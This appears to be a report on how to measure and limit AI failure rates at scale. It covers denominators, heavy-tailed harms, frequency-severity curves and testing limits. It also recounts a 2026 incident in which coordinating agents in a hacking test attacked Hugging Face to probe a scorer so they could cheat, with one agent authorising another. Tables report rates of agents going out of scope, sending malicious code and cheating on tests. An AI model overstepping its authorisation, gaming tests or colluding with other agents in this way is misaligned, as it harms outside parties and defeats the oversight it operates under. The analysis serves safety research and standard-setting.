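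Failure rates for a single model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, can differ widely. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports another AISI result, on how often models cheat in cybersecurity tests. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI found in its own test that Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time".

| Source | Bad action | Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
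|---|---|---|
| Axios, on AISI's cheating results | Attempting an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal | 12.6 percent of runs |
| AISI, July test on the live internet | Acting against real people or organizations | 2.9 percent of runs |
| Souly and colleagues, simulation | Attempting to deliver malicious code to an outside project | 6.3 percent of runs |
| Järviniemi and colleagues, rerun of the simulation | Same as above | 7 percent of runs |
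| Socket, on OpenAI's test | Going beyond the authorized target | 48 percent "of the time" |

Even the ranking of the models can change from one test to another. OpenAI reported 0 percent for Astra and 48 percent for Sol, but in AISI's simulation Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's. Both results could be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations and counted different actions. A buyer who saw only one of them could misjudge which model is safer. The phrase "of the time" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to runs, tasks or hours.

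### How easy traffic lowers a rate

AISI's scenarios raise the failure rate by concentrating on hard cases, while everyday traffic lowers it because most requests give a model little opportunity to do harm.

Suppose a company finds that one in a thousand of its chatbot's weekly users shows signs of a mental health crisis. This is a rate of risky situations, not of failures, since it includes everyone the chatbot helped. If the chatbot responds badly to one in ten of these people, its failure rate is 10 percent among users in crisis and one in 10,000 among all weekly users. If users average 20 conversations a week and each affected user has only one bad conversation, the rate is one in 200,000 conversations, and the company could truthfully publish any of these numbers.

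Suppose the company adds a menu translator that doubles the number of users without bringing in anyone else in crisis. The failure rate among all weekly users falls to one in 20,000, but the chatbot still fails as many people as before. A company could use this to hide worsening performance. If the chatbot began responding badly to 15 percent of people in crisis instead of 10, the overall rate would still be lower than before the company added the translator.

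We also can't convert a weekly share into a yearly one without knowing whether the same people are counted each week. If one in a thousand users is in crisis each week, the yearly share is still one in a thousand if they are always the same users, but about one in twenty if they are different users each week and everyone uses the chatbot all year.

One remedy is to count only the occasions when the failure could occur. The FAA does this when it sets a limit per flight, instead of per hour, for a failure that matters only during landing. The chatbot company could likewise set its limit per conversation with a person in crisis. Adding a menu translator wouldn't affect that rate, but worse handling of those conversations would raise it.

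However, at this scale an automated judge usually has to decide which conversations belong in the denominator, and it can make errors. If it misses people who hide their distress, and the chatbot serves those people worst, the published rate will be too low. If it flags anyone who mentions feeling sad, the added easy conversations will again lower the rate. The company would have to set the judge's criteria in advance and report any changes to them.

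Tests on realistic work are still useful because they show how often risky situations arise. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. These tasks are closer to everyday use than AISI's scenarios, but probably include few in which an agent has run out of legitimate options. A developer could combine both kinds of evidence by estimating how often each risky situation occurs in everyday use, then testing the model many times in that situation to measure how often it fails. Multiplying the two rates gives that situation's contribution to the overall failure rate.

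### Counts or rates

Some people would rather count failures than calculate a rate. It is harder to make a count look better than it should, because adding easy traffic doesn't reduce it. A count is also closer to what the public cares about. Someone whose medical record has leaked isn't helped by learning that the assistant handled ten million other conversations correctly. A count is also often the only figure outsiders have.

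Counts are a poor way to compare systems. Suppose one assistant has 50 serious failures in a million conversations and a smaller competitor has 5 in 10,000. The first has ten times as many failures but a tenth of the failure rate. If both handle similar requests, moving the competitor's users to the larger assistant would prevent nine out of ten of the failures those users encounter, while raising the larger assistant's count. A regulator who looked only at counts might penalize the safer product because more people use it.

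A count can also fall without the system becoming safer, because users leave, victims stop reporting, or the developer stops looking. In July, AISI noticed the attacks because its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system. With weaker monitoring, its count might have been zero.

A developer can avoid most of these problems by publishing both the number of failures and the amount of use for each kind of situation. Others can then calculate whichever rate they need. Choosing a rate is harder when setting a limit than when reporting failures, because a fixed rate permits more failures as use grows, as it does for a growing fleet of aircraft.

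## Rare failures across billions of interactions

A tiny failure rate can still mean many failures if a system gets enough use. Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count* reports that ChatGPT was handling more than 2.5 billion prompts a day by mid-2025, up from 1 billion in December 2024. If one response in a million were a bad action, there would be 2,500 bad actions a day. At one in a billion, there would still be about 900 a year.

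### From a rate to a yearly count

The table below covers a service of ChatGPT's size and a smaller one with a million prompts a day, such as a large bank's assistant. The rates are hypothetical, and each prompt gets one response.

| Failure rate per response | Failures per day at 2.5 billion prompts a day | Failures per year at 2.5 billion prompts a day | Failures per year at 1 million prompts a day |
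|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.5 million | 910 million | 365,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 250,000 | 91 million | 36,500 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 25,000 | 9.1 million | 3,650 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,500 | 910,000 | 365 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 250 | 91,000 | 37 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 25 | 9,100 | 4 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 | 910 | One in 3 years |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | One in 4 days | 91 | One in 27 years |
| 10⁻¹¹ | One in 40 days | 9 | One in 270 years |
| 10⁻¹² | One in 400 days | 0.9 | One in 2,700 years |

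To average one failure a year, the bank's assistant would need a failure rate of one in 365 million, and ChatGPT would need a rate of one in 910 billion, which is 2,500 times lower.

ChatGPT probably receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day by now. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts its weekly users at over 700 million in mid-2025, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* gives 1.2 billion for late September 2026. If the average user still sends as many messages as before, the total is now about 4.3 billion a day. That average may have changed, though. OpenAI found that people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up, but many new users would lower the average.

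Heavy use also exposes failures that a light test would miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6 percent but rose to 64 percent.

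Few people would type the same request 10,000 times, but among billions of prompts many will be nearly identical. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, so some of the increase could come from scoring errors. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of the requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. For another model, Olmo-3-7B, it flagged answers to only 18 percent of the requests, so its error rate was probably lower than one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's answers.

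### The same number in aviation

Airliners accumulate flight hours much more slowly than ChatGPT accumulates responses. If we roughly assume that the world has 25,000 airliners and that each flies 3,000 hours a year, they fly 75 million hours a year in total. ChatGPT gives 910 billion responses a year, or about 12,000 for every flight hour.

Aviation limits each catastrophic failure condition to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. At that rate, a failure condition present in every airliner in the world would occur about once in 13 years. The same limit per response would allow ChatGPT 2.5 failures a day. To have only one failure in 13 years, ChatGPT would need a failure rate of about one in 12 trillion responses.

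The gap depends partly on the unit of exposure. If we counted user-weeks instead of responses, 700 million weekly users would produce about 36 billion a year, or nearly 500 times the airliners' flight hours. The comparison also doesn't show which technology is more dangerous, because a catastrophic failure in flight may kill hundreds of people, while a bad answer may harm nobody. But an AI developer that adopts a failure rate of one in a billion because aviation uses it shouldn't expect as few failures as aviation has.

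### Risk to one person and to everyone

In mid-2025, ChatGPT's weekly users each sent an average of about 3.6 prompts a day, or 1,300 a year. At a failure rate of one in a million prompts, an average user has about a one-in-770 chance of encountering a failure in a given year. At one in a billion, the chance is one in 770,000. Many people would accept that risk for a useful assistant, even though there would still be about 910 failures a year across all weekly users.

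Someone deciding whether to use the assistant cares mainly about their own risk, while a health ministry or a court system has to deal with the total number of failures. If the number of users doubles and their habits stay the same, the total doubles but each user's risk is unchanged. If the existing users send twice as many prompts, both double. A limit on the failure rate per response doesn't cap either of them. At a rate of one in a million, someone who sends 100 prompts a day has a 3.6 percent chance of encountering a failure each year, about 28 times the average user's risk.

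The assistant can also harm people who never use it. It might tell an employer that a job applicant has a criminal record when she doesn't, or an agent might break into the systems of a company that has no connection with its user. The risk to these bystanders grows as other people use the assistant more, and they may get little in return.

### Should the limit tighten as use grows?

One argument for keeping the tolerated failure rate fixed as use grows is that the benefits grow too. If an assistant is worth having for a million people despite its failures, it's hard to see why it would stop being worth having when another million sign up, since they face the same odds of failure and get the same help. A limit that tightened with size would also be easy to evade, because a company could split its assistant into ten brands, each with a tenth of the users, and harm just as many people.

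A regulator could prevent the evasion by applying the limit to the underlying model instead of the brand. The argument about benefits is harder to answer, but it assumes that new uses are as valuable and as safe as old ones. According to UNU, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent to over 70 percent in a year. Those messages may be just as valuable, but a balance of benefits and harms worked out for last year's use may no longer hold. The argument also leaves out bystanders, who didn't consent to the risk.

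Others argue that society can absorb only so many failures. Suppose a poison-control center can take 50 extra calls a day. If a medical assistant's mistakes cause 20 calls, everyone gets help. If they cause 200, most callers have to wait and some get sicker, so each mistake does more harm. Society can expand its capacity, and the developer could help pay for that, but training doctors and investigators takes years, while ChatGPT's daily prompts grew two and a half times in well under a year.

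Some failures can't be undone, but that alone is a limited reason to tighten the tolerated rate as use grows. A fatal dosing error is just as irreversible in a small deployment as in a large one, and a large deployment may also save more lives. Irreversibility is a stronger reason when one failure could destroy something everyone depends on, because no amount of extra use could make up for the loss. It then makes sense to limit the chance that such a failure ever happens across the whole deployment. If we accept a one-in-1,000 chance per year and the system gives n responses a year, the failure rate per response must be about 0.001/n. For ChatGPT that is roughly one in 900 trillion, and ten times as much use would require a rate ten times lower.

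I find a more ordinary argument about cost the most convincing for everyday harms.

A precaution that is too expensive for a small deployment can be worth the money for a large one, even if benefits and harms grow at the same pace. Suppose a better training method would cut a model's failure rate from one in 100,000 to one in a million and cost $10 million a year. For the bank's assistant, it would prevent about 3,300 failures a year, at a cost of roughly $3,000 per failure prevented. For ChatGPT, it would prevent 8.2 million a year, at about $1.20 each.

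Much of the work of making a model safer happens once and benefits every copy, so a larger deployment should usually have a lower limit on its failure rate. Other precautions become more burdensome as use grows. Running a second model to check each answer costs more, and a more cautious model refuses a larger number of harmless requests. The limit therefore needn't fall as fast as use grows. If use increased tenfold and the limit fell to a third of its previous level, each response would be safer, although the permitted number of failures would still more than triple.

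### When copies fail together

These totals don't show whether failures happen one at a time or all at once. Copies of one model share its faults, so a single fault can make many copies fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, two assistants could each average 1,000 failures a year, one through scattered, unrelated failures and the other through a hidden fault with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a million failures at once.

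| | Scattered failures | Hidden shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures in a typical year | About 1,000 | 0 |
| Chance of no failures in ten years | Practically zero | 99 percent |
| Failures in a one-in-1,000 bad year | About 1,100 | 1,000,000 |

Anyone comparing ten-year safety records would almost certainly choose the assistant with the hidden fault. Its developer would have no failures to learn from, and hospitals or insurers would have no reason to prepare. When failures are scattered, the developer can study last year's cases and insurers can set a sensible premium. One advantage of a shared fault is that a single repair fixes every copy, but someone has to find the fault first.

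A yearly average can also obscure common-cause failures. Suppose a faulty update makes one ChatGPT response in 1,000 harmful, and engineers withdraw it after an hour. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, the update would cause about 104,000 failures in that hour. That is about one in nine million responses over the year, so the service could still meet a yearly limit of one in a million. If the engineers took a whole day, the update would cause 2.5 million failures and the service would exceed the limit. How quickly a developer can detect and reverse a fault may therefore matter as much as how rarely faults occur.

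### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended them to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

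The agents shared several causes of failure. Most of the activity came from one internal research model. Many agents also had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents already knew how to produce the answers the test required, but they mistakenly thought an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were worried about, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

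The safeguards also failed together, because OpenAI had not applied its usual production protections or its monitoring of agents' reasoning to these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The agents also influenced each other, so shared causes don't fully explain the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. Some agents refused to take part. One agent had doubts about running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent gave it permission and a six-minute deadline. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

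Testers would not have predicted this by multiplying one agent's failure rate by the number of agents. Suppose they had correctly found that an agent working alone has a one-in-10,000 chance of attacking an outside company. If they had assumed that 1,200 agents would act independently, they would have expected an average of 0.12 attackers and an 89 percent chance of none.

A more realistic calculation would include the chance that agents find each other. Suppose one agent in 20,000 starts a message board that others discover, and agents attack outsiders only after joining one. Testing each agent alone would never reveal an attack, no matter how many tests were run. But if 20,000 agents ran together, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one would start a board, and hundreds of agents might then join an attack. These numbers are invented, but they show how a group can have a high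 risk of failure even when each member would behave well alone.

The group may also have been more capable than any one of its members. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the same milestones, even if it had run for a long time. METR didn't run experiments to check this, and it notes that coordination may sometimes have distracted the agents. If METR is right, cooperation both involved more agents in the failure and made it more severe.

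METR's figures are approximate. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the removals didn't affect its conclusions except where noted. Even large errors in the counts would leave a wide gap between 0.12 attackers and about 700.

The test conditions were also far from ordinary use. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. If each agent's chance of starting a message board also fell 100-fold, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents would start one would drop from 63 percent to about 1 percent, but it would return to 63 percent with two million agents running together.

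A standard for large deployments needs to limit failures that happen together, as well as the average failure rate. It could, for example, allow no more than a one-in-1,000 chance per year that a single cause produces over 10,000 failures. Developers would have to test agents in groups and look for causes of failure that could affect many copies.

They could also release each update to 1 percent of users first. If the update made one response in 1,000 harmful, a one-day trial at ChatGPT's scale would produce 25,000 harmful responses, compared with 2.5 million in a full release, and engineers could stop the release. But a small trial can miss failures that only appear in large groups. In the message-board example, a trial with 200 agents instead of 20,000 would have only a 1 percent chance of producing a board, so the developer would probably see nothing wrong and release the agents to everyone.

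## Why an average misleads when a few harms are enormous

Suppose system A fails once in 1,000 uses and each failure does one unit of harm, while system B fails once in a million uses and each failure does 10,000 units. A limit on failure rates would favor B, which fails a thousand times less often. But over a million uses, B does 10,000 units of harm on average, ten times as much as A's 1,000.

Testing would also make B look better. In 100,000 uses, A would fail about 100 times, while B would have a 90 percent chance of not failing at all. Testers who never saw B fail would not know how much harm a failure could do.

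A and B are unusually simple because each one's failures are all equally severe. A real coding agent's bad actions might range from deleting a comment to deleting a hospital's database. Their average severity then depends on how often the worst cases happen, which people have seen least.

### Heavy tails

Harms are heavy-tailed when the largest cases dominate the total and the average. In the usual example, the Pareto distribution, the probability that a failure does more harm than x is (θ/x)^α, where θ is the smallest possible harm. The tail exponent α determines how quickly large harms become rare. Doubling x divides the probability by four when α is 2, but only by two when α is 1.

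For α above 1, the mean is αθ/(α − 1) and the median is θ × 2^(1/α). The worst fraction P of cases accounts for a fraction P^((α − 1)/α) of the total harm.

| Tail exponent | Share of total harm from the worst 1 percent of cases | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 percent | 1.2 |
| 2 | 10 percent | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 22 percent | 1.9 |
| 1.1 | 66 percent | 5.9 |

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* reports a tail exponent of about 1.1 for wealth in the United States, which implies that the richest fifth of people hold about 86 percent of the wealth.

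At an exponent of 1 or below, the mean is infinite. We can sort the failures into bands by harm, from 1 to 2 units, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, and so on. At an exponent of 1, each band has half as many failures as the one before, but they are twice as bad. Every band therefore adds the same amount to the mean, and the number of bands is unlimited. At an exponent of 2, each band adds half as much as the one before, so the sum is finite. At 1.1, each band adds only 7 percent less than the one before, so the sum is still finite, but much of it comes from failures so rare that hardly anyone will ever observe them.

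The St. Petersburg lottery works the same way. It pays $2 with probability one-half, $4 with probability one-quarter, $8 with probability one-eighth, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected payoff, so the expected payoff is infinite. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) note that few people would pay more than $20 to play.

### Why a sample usually comes out too low

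The average harm in any real set of failures is finite, even if the true mean is infinite. When the true mean is infinite, the average tends to keep rising as more failures occur, instead of settling on a value.

A sample can be badly misleading even when the true mean is finite. At an exponent of 1.1, the true mean is 11 times the smallest harm. In a typical sample of 1,000 failures, the worst failure does about 745 times the smallest harm. But about half of the true mean comes from failures worse than that, which the sample doesn't contain, so its average is usually well below the true mean. Occasionally, a sample includes a gigantic failure and its average is far too high.

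Collecting more data helps only slowly when a few harms are enormous. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) proposes measuring how heavy a tail is by how quickly the observed mean steadies as data are added. With a thin tail, four times as much data halves the typical error in the mean, but with a tail exponent of 1.1, halving it takes about 2,000 times as much.

### Harms with heavy tails

Many of the harms that people worry about from AI resemble harms that already have very heavy tails. Chen and Wang collect estimates from other researchers:

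| Type of harm | Estimated tail exponent |
|---|---|
| Losses from cyber incidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Losses from nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Losses from earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Banks' losses from errors, fraud and failed systems | 0.7 to 1.2 |

*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examines monetary losses from cyber incidents between 2008 and 2020. It also finds that most of these losses appear to come from a distribution with an infinite mean, regardless of business sector.

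These exponents are uncertain because they depend on the few largest losses. A common method, the Hill estimator, takes the k largest losses, divides each by the smallest of them, averages the logarithms of those ratios and inverts the result. If the four largest losses are $80 million, $40 million, $20 million and $10 million, the estimate is 0.96. A variant that divides by three instead of four when averaging gives 0.72. Real data sets have more large losses, but the uncertainty can still matter. In the study of banks, six of the eight lines of business had exponents below 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two of them.

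War has one of the longest records. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. It estimates an exponent of about 0.67, or 0.63 after adjusting casualties to today's world population. Historical counts are often guesses, and one eighth-century rebellion in China may have killed 13 million people or a tenth of that. Cirillo and Taleb therefore repeated the estimate on 100,000 resampled versions of the data, and fewer than 0.5 percent gave an exponent of 1 or more.

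They also found that conflicts with more than 5 million casualties occurred 93 years apart on average. If such wars happen at random, about half of all 60-year periods would have none. Sixty years without one is therefore weak evidence that the world has become safer, and a few years without an AI disaster would be even weaker evidence that AI is safe.

### What is known about harms from AI

Nobody has a reliable tail exponent for harms from AI, partly because incident databases rarely measure harm in units that can be added up. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyzes 1,498 incidents from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology tracker that scores the severity of ten kinds of harm from 0 to 5. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents scored 1 and only 10 scored 5.

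These scores rank incidents but don't measure how much worse one is than another. If each step up the scale doubles the harm, the ten worst incidents together did about a seventh as much harm as the 1,166 mildest. If each step multiplies the harm by ten, they did 86 times as much. The same data therefore fit either a thin tail or a heavy one. Giudici and colleagues add that severity information in such databases is often noisy or missing.

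*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the worst AI incidents are becoming more severe, from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Its evidence is a series of examples rather than a measured distribution, and its lead author works for a company that insures AI risks. But it plausibly attributes the trend to AI agents gaining capability faster than reliability, since a more capable agent can do more damage when it fails.

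Clustered failures could also make enormous losses more likely, since a fault in one widely used model can cause many small losses at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that the largest possible loss grows with the number of insured businesses that rely on the same model, and that a premium high enough to cover it would be more than those businesses would pay.

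### Forecasting an event and forecasting its cost

A failure rate is the share of uses in which a system acted badly, so it records each use only as a yes or a no. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues that people often mistake yes-or-no answers for estimates of how large a loss would be. He describes a trader who predicted that the market would rise but had bet that it would fall. The trader's boss was angry, but the prediction and the bet were consistent, because the trader thought that a rise was more likely but that a fall could be enormous.

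Multiplying the probability of exceeding a damage threshold by the threshold itself can greatly understate the expected cost, even when the probability is correct. Suppose a developer correctly estimates that a system has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing more than $1 million in damage. Multiplying gives an expected cost of $1,000 a year, but the damage may be far more than $1 million. For a Pareto distribution with exponent α, the average harm among cases above any threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold. At an exponent of 1.1, that is $11 million, so the expected cost is $11,000 a year. If the damage followed a bell curve instead, the average harm in these rare cases would be close to $1 million, and the $1,000 estimate would be nearly right.

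Taleb also shows why yes-or-no measures are appealing. Each event counts as 0 or 1, however much harm it does, so the observed frequency converges quickly even when the harm has a heavy tail. A developer can therefore know a failure rate quite precisely while knowing very little about the harm.

Failure rates are still useful. If a developer halves a system's failure rate and the mix of severities stays the same, harms of every size become half as frequent, even if nobody can calculate the average. The danger is that the mix may change. An update that eliminates thousands of trivial mistakes but introduces a rare, disastrous one would lower the failure rate while turning a system like A into one like B.

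### The objection that harm is finite

A company can't lose more than it is worth, and a war can't kill more people than are alive. Any harm with an upper bound has a finite mean, so one could argue that expected harm always exists and that infinite means are a mathematical curiosity.

If losses have a maximum, their mean is finite, but it may still be impossible to estimate from the available data. Suppose losses start at $1,000 and have a tail exponent of 0.65. The median loss is about $2,900. The mean is about $358,000 if no loss can exceed $1 billion, $803,000 if the maximum is $10 billion, and $1.8 million if it is $100 billion. Someone with records of 500 losses would have a 94 percent chance of seeing none that reached $1 billion. In that case, the records would look the same under all three maximums, although the highest mean is about five times the lowest.

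In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015), the proposed solution is to estimate the mean from the shape of the tail instead of averaging the observed harms. The method has three steps:

1. Choose the lowest harm L to include and the highest possible harm H, and replace each observed harm Y with L − H × log((H − Y)/(H − L)). This barely changes harms far below H but stretches those near H toward infinity.
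2. Fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the new values, which no longer have an upper bound.
3. Reverse the transformation and calculate the mean of the original harms, which Taleb and Cirillo call the shadow mean.

Among conflicts with more than 145,000 casualties, after adjusting the counts to today's population, Cirillo and Taleb found an observed average of 17.7 million casualties. They estimated the true average, which they call the shadow mean, at 36.9 million. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) reports a later estimate that the true mean of war casualties is at least three times the observed mean.

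The method still needs a value for H, though for war the exact value makes little difference. When Cirillo and Taleb raised the maximum from 7.2 billion people to 9 billion, the shadow mean rose only to 40.4 million. World population also limits deaths from AI, but economic damage has no comparably clear maximum. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers withdrew coverage.

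### A separate limit for each severity class

If a regulator knows how severe the harms are, as with A and B, it can limit expected harm. A limit of 0.005 units per use would allow A (0.001) and rule out B (0.01). If the average is too uncertain, the regulator can instead limit how often harms of different sizes occur. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes both approaches. A limit may consist of one pair of likelihood and severity values, such as an expected value, or of several pairs.

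The simplest version with several pairs gives each severity class its own maximum rate, as aviation does. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 uses for harms below 100 units, and one in ten million for harms of 100 units or more. A just passes, but B fails because its rate for serious harms is ten times the limit.

But the top class has no upper bound on the size of harms. Suppose system C fails once in 100 million uses and does a billion units of harm each time. Its failure rate is a tenth of the limit for serious harms, but its expected harm is 1,000 times B's. Adding a stricter class for harms above a million units would rule out C, but that class would have no upper bound either, so a system that does even greater harm could still meet its limit.

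### Frequency-severity curves

A frequency-severity curve, or F-N curve, avoids the problem by replacing the classes with a continuous limit. For every amount of harm N, the curve shows the frequency F of events that do at least that much harm. Engineers use these curves to assess the risks of chemical plants and dams, usually with N as the number of deaths. A regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and the system's curve must stay on or below it.

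For a million uses a year, the limit might be F = 1,000/N, where F is the number of events allowed each year with at least N units of harm. This allows a thousand events a year with at least one unit of harm, but only one every ten years with at least 10,000.

| System | Harm per failure | Failures per year | Maximum under the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 10,000 | 1 | One in 10 years |
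| C | 1 billion | One in 100 years | One in a million years |

A is just within the limit, B exceeds it by a factor of 10 and C by a factor of 10,000. The curve can also account for clustered failures. If one faulty update harms 10,000 people, the curve shows one event with a large N, while a rate per response would count 10,000 small failures.

This line permits more harm than it appears to. A system whose failures followed it exactly would have a tail exponent of 1, so its expected harm would be infinite unless something limited the largest event. Even if no event could do more than a billion units of harm, the line would permit about 21,700 units a year, more than twice B's average. A steeper line, F = 1,000/N², would limit expected harm to 2,000 units a year even if event size had no limit. But it would require dangerous systems to fail much less often. B could fail no more than once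 in 100,000 years, a rate too low for anyone to confirm by observation.

### Expected shortfall

Banks and insurers often use expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1 percent of years. At a million uses a year, A averages about 1,100 units of harm in its worst 1 percent of years, and B averages about 44,000, or 40 times as much. The gap between the two systems is wider in expected shortfall than in expected harm because A does about the same amount of harm every year, while B does none in 37 percent of years and tens of thousands of units in others.

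The result depends on whether the cases are years or individual uses. If we average over the worst 1 percent of uses, A scores 0.1 and B scores 1. The difference is again a factor of ten because nearly all of those uses are harmless. A standard that uses expected shortfall has to specify the period as well as the percentage.

Heavy tails cause the same trouble for expected shortfall, the average of the worst cases, as they do for the ordinary average. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) notes that expected shortfall doesn't exist when the mean is infinite. Even when it exists, the error in estimating it is typically much larger than the error in estimating where the worst cases begin. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) finds that, with N observations from a Pareto distribution and no assumption beyond a finite mean, no method can in general reliably estimate expected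 shortfall for tail probabilities below some constant divided by N. A developer with 1,000 recorded failures therefore has little basis for estimating the average of the worst one in a million.

One substitute is median shortfall, the middle value among the worst cases, which *A multivariate piecing-together approach with an application to operational loss data* (2012) uses for bank losses. It exists for any tail exponent and is much steadier, but only because it ignores how bad the very worst cases are. Among the worst three uses in every million, B typically does harm in one and none in the other two, so its median shortfall at that level is zero.

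Expected shortfall is most useful when harm has a credible maximum. When it doesn't, F-N curves are a better basis for a standard, because they require a decision about each level of harm instead of one number for all of them. But the part of the curve that covers the largest harms still depends on estimating the frequency of events that may never have happened.

### When average behavior is enough

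Another approach is to limit how much damage a failure can do. If B's operator used backups and spending limits to keep every failure below 100 units of harm, B would average less than 100 units per million uses, which is less than a tenth of A's harm. B's failure rate would stay the same.

In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a situation as low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only average behavior matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the system starts behaving badly, people can then correct it before the damage adds up to much. A situation is not low-stakes if the system could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training.

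Christiano states the goal mathematically. A system makes T decisions, one after another, and its total utility (the value of the results) should fall short of a well-aligned system's by no more than O(ρk√T). The symbols mean the following:

- **T** is the number of decisions.
- **ρ** (rho) is an upper bound on how much difference one decision can make to expected utility, assuming the system makes aligned decisions from then on.
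- **k** is the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions. The system can learn from everything up to decision t in time for decision t + k.
- **O(...)** means "at most a constant multiple of" the expression in parentheses once T is large.

Because the bound grows with √T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks as the system makes more decisions. If it made a hundred times as many, the total shortfall would grow tenfold and the average would fall to a tenth.

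The bound also shows why B is harder to manage than A. Suppose each makes a million decisions worth a million units in total, and retraining takes effect after 10 decisions. If we ignore the constant and take ρ to be the harm of one failure, A's bound is 1 × 10 × 1,000, or 10,000 units, which is 1 percent of the total value. B's bound is 100 million units, which is 100 times the total value, so B could meet it and still do more harm than good.

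Large deployments can violate the condition even when each decision is nearly harmless. If ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion prompts a day and its developer needs a week to retrain it, k is 17.5 billion. Even if each response could do at most one dollar of damage, the system could in principle do $17.5 billion of damage before retraining took effect. Reducing k by withdrawing a faulty model quickly would help as much as reducing ρ, because the potential damage depends on the product of k and ρ.

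Christiano's argument that training can reach this goal assumes that developers can score decisions correctly, which he treats as the main unsolved part of the low-stakes problem. It also assumes that a bound similar to one proved for simpler problems holds when neural networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a model to improve its score. Mathematicians have proved a bound proportional to √T for this method when the problem has a simple, bowl-like shape, but neural networks don't have that shape. Christiano thinks a similar bound is reasonable to expect for them, but he has no proof.

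He also warns that low-stakes decisions can add up to a disaster. Even if safeguards meant that any major change took thousands of small steps, AI systems could do enormous harm through steps whose combined effect people didn't understand. Suppose an assistant helps a government revise its regulations, and each of 1,000 revisions weakens public oversight by 0.1 percent. No single revision would count as a serious failure under a severity class or an F-N curve, but together they would leave only 37 percent of the original oversight. Retraining wouldn't prevent this if the people who scored the revisions had approved every one.

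## Whether a very low failure rate can be demonstrated

A limit on failure rates is useful only if someone can check whether a system meets it. Testers can show that a chatbot takes a bad action in fewer than one in a million short responses, but only if they recognize every failure and the tests have the same mix of requests as real use. For much lower rates, and for agents that work for hours on each task, testers must rely on forecasts whose assumptions are hard to check.

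### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)^n. If testers see no failures, they can reject any value of p that would have made such a clean result less than 5 percent likely. The highest value they can't reject follows in three steps:

1. Set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
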